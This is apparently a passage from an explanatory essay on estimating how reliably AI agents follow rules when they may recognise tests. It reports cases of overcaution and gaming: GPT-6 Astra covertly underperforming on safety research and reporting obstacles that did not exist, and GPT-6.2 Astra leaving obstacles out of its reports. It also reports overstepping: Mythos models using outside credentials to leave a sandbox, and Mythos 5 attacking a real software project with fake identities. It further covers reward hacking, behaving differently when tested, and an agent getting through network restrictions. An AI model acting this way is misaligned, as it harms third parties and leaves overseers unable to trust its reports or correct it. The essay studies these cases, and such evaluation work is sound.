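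Models may judge themselves less well on research, where no public event settles the answer. Anthropic had teams of people use Claude Mythos 5.2 in two research exercises. The system card, its published report on the model's tests, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model tended to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it, yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A manager who relies on the model's assessment of its own ideas could easily over-trust it, even if its forecasts of public events are excellent.

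An agent may also act against its own estimates. Stair AI (2026) had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup and recorded their reasoning. In 24% of bets, the agents went against the outcome their reasoning most supported. Such a bet can be sensible if the price is low enough. If an agent gives a team a 60% chance of winning, a ticket that pays \$1 if the team fails to win is worth 40 cents, so the agent should buy it at 25 cents. Stronger evidence of a problem is that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. Stair AI sells software for auditing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

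### Conduct under different conditions

Forecasting tests measure what a system can do. A hospital also needs to know whether an agent will break a rule to finish a job, and test conditions matter much more when measuring this than when measuring forecasting ability.

Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks had no solution within it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

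| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% may be a real improvement. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In the hospital example, this would be a rise in $a$ with no measurement of $b$.

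Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, drew a similar conclusion about its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Counting Astra's remarks about being tested may not show how often it recognises a test, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. Tests are also hard to disguise. When AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

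Two tests of the same tendency can even rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. AISI ran simulations in which a model could attack third parties outside the scope of its task, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
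|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an attack on a third party | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Someone choosing the safer model would pick Astra from the first row and Sol from the second. The wording of the task also mattered. Astra's rate in AISI's simulations fell substantially when the instructions prohibited anything not listed.

### When a warning makes no difference

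A model that treats a situation as a test may behave worse, because it may treat the people involved as imaginary. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the model's first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attack failed.

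The test conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what the models can do. Cyber Daily adds that the testers had set up the tasks wrongly, so the tasks had no apparent solution. Anthropic argues that the bad conduct in incidents of this kind is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is also a prediction about use based on behaviour under test.

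AISI then investigated the cause in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Researchers restarted the model from a summary of its earlier actions, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, it often agreed that it would. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

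These results complicate the hospital example, in which an agent first judges whether it is in a test and then acts accordingly. Mythos 5's statements that its targets were simulated may have been more justifications for continuing the attack than reasons for starting it. If so, a model's statements about its situation would not be enough to predict its behaviour. The choice of model made far more difference than the warning. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

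Grading can also bring out bad conduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading. When the experimenters told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it would otherwise refuse to do. This model's test record would make it look worse than it is in ordinary use, so marking every score down can't correct for test conditions.

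### A fault that users found first

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some of their safety projects. It abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

OpenAI then built a test, which it described in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). It gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives the gap that remained as OpenAI excluded more of the runs:

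| Runs excluded | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those with any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubt is related to the gap, though it can't show that doubt causes it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi notes that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. That would make the gap about 9 points, and the increase fits OpenAI's explanation well.

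Earlier tests of other models would not have prepared anyone for this. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had found no confirmed sabotage but frequent refusals, which at least show the user that the work isn't done.

### Further variables or a moving target

One response is to add the new conditions to the estimate, as the second ferry pilot did with fog. OpenAI's experiment supports this approach, since a team that knows about the gap can use separate estimates of 10% for tasks that look like safety research and 16% for the others. Testers can also vary how a task's limits are worded and whether a grader is present, while keeping the other conditions the same.

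Even suspicion of being tested can go into the calculation, provided the system sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose engineers think two possibilities equally likely. Either the agent always keeps to its permissions, or it does so only when it recognises a test. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it always does after a run of tests without a failure:

| Share of tests it would recognise | After 10 tests | After 100 tests |
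|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | above 99.9% |
| 99% | 53% | 73% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an AI agent behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A hundred clean tests would almost rule out such an agent if it missed the signs of a test one time in ten, but they would be no evidence against one that never missed them. Engineers may not know which kind of agent they have, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

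An estimate of reliability can be correct for one version of a model under listed conditions, even if the model reacts to being measured. The models in these experiments reacted to signs of a test, to the wording of a task or to the presence of a grader, and none of these reactions required access to the model's reliability figure. The experiments therefore don't show the problem of the bank whose thieves read each forecast and then defeat it, which is the strongest form of the other response, that no estimate can stay correct.

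The objection is much stronger for a series of versions. Developers retrain models after bad results, so the tests help shape the next system they will measure. Newer systems also seem to recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra, which had shown more than Sol. Each such increase moves engineers down the table, and the same number of clean tests is then weaker evidence. A hospital should treat a test record as evidence only about the version tested.

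Bad test results are still useful, because an agent that breaks rules in many tests has shown that it will do so under some conditions. A company can hold it back without knowing how often it would break rules in use. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but held it back after internal tests found that it was worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable at explaining what it had done.

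Examining real use is the most direct way to learn about $b$. OpenAI searched records of its employees' everyday work with Astra for cases where the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. It found them in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These are lower bounds, because most of the gap in the coding test remained even without any such statement. A company also can't rely on the model's own account of its work, because GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The hospital would do better to compare the agent's reports with the database's own log of which records it opened.

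### Safety arguments for a stated setting

A hospital can also try to make the unknown rate matter less. AISI describes a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The argument may include test scores, but also facts about the setting that don't depend on how the system behaves.

Suppose a hospital is worried that the agent will send patient records outside, and a network filter blocks all but 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the agent makes an attempt in 1% of cases, records leave the hospital in 1 case in 100,000. If it makes one attempt in every case, they leave in 1 case in 1,000. The hospital can promise that the rate will be no higher than 1 in 1,000 without knowing anything about $b$.

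This calculation assumes that the filter fails at random. An agent that finds a gap and uses it every time could get past the filter far more often than calculated, and *Digital Trends* reports that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the training run. The argument also holds only for the setting it describes, so a case written for an agent on a closed network would not have covered AISI's July test, where the agents had open internet access.

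In 2024, AISI published a template for a simpler argument, that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out a cyberattack. Such arguments stop working as models improve. OpenAI has determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, which the company uses for abilities that call for its strongest safeguards. A safety case for that model therefore has to rest on its safeguards, its behaviour or the limits of the environment it runs in.

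### Outside evaluators

Somebody, preferably from outside the company, also has to check that the setting is as the company describes it. AISI and METR, another organisation that tests AI systems, both examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, Help Net Security reports. But according to thezvi, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. So even an outside evaluator may test a slightly different system from the one people use.

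Tests before release also can't show how a model behaves in everyday work, where the fault in Astra first appeared. Evaluators can study some of that work too, and can disagree with the company about it. Around the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at the company by a factor of about 1.9. Having this separate figure allowed thezvi to argue, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, against Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of its risk thresholds. METR's figure concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two fairly close in ability.

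Companies still have some control over what outsiders see. AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express, so a developer could presumably offer less. Evaluators may also have good reason to leave details out of a report, since a full account of a weakness could help an attacker. But when a report doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether the evaluators looked for it and found nothing or lacked the access to look. Evaluators could reduce this doubt by publishing what they could access and marking each omission.
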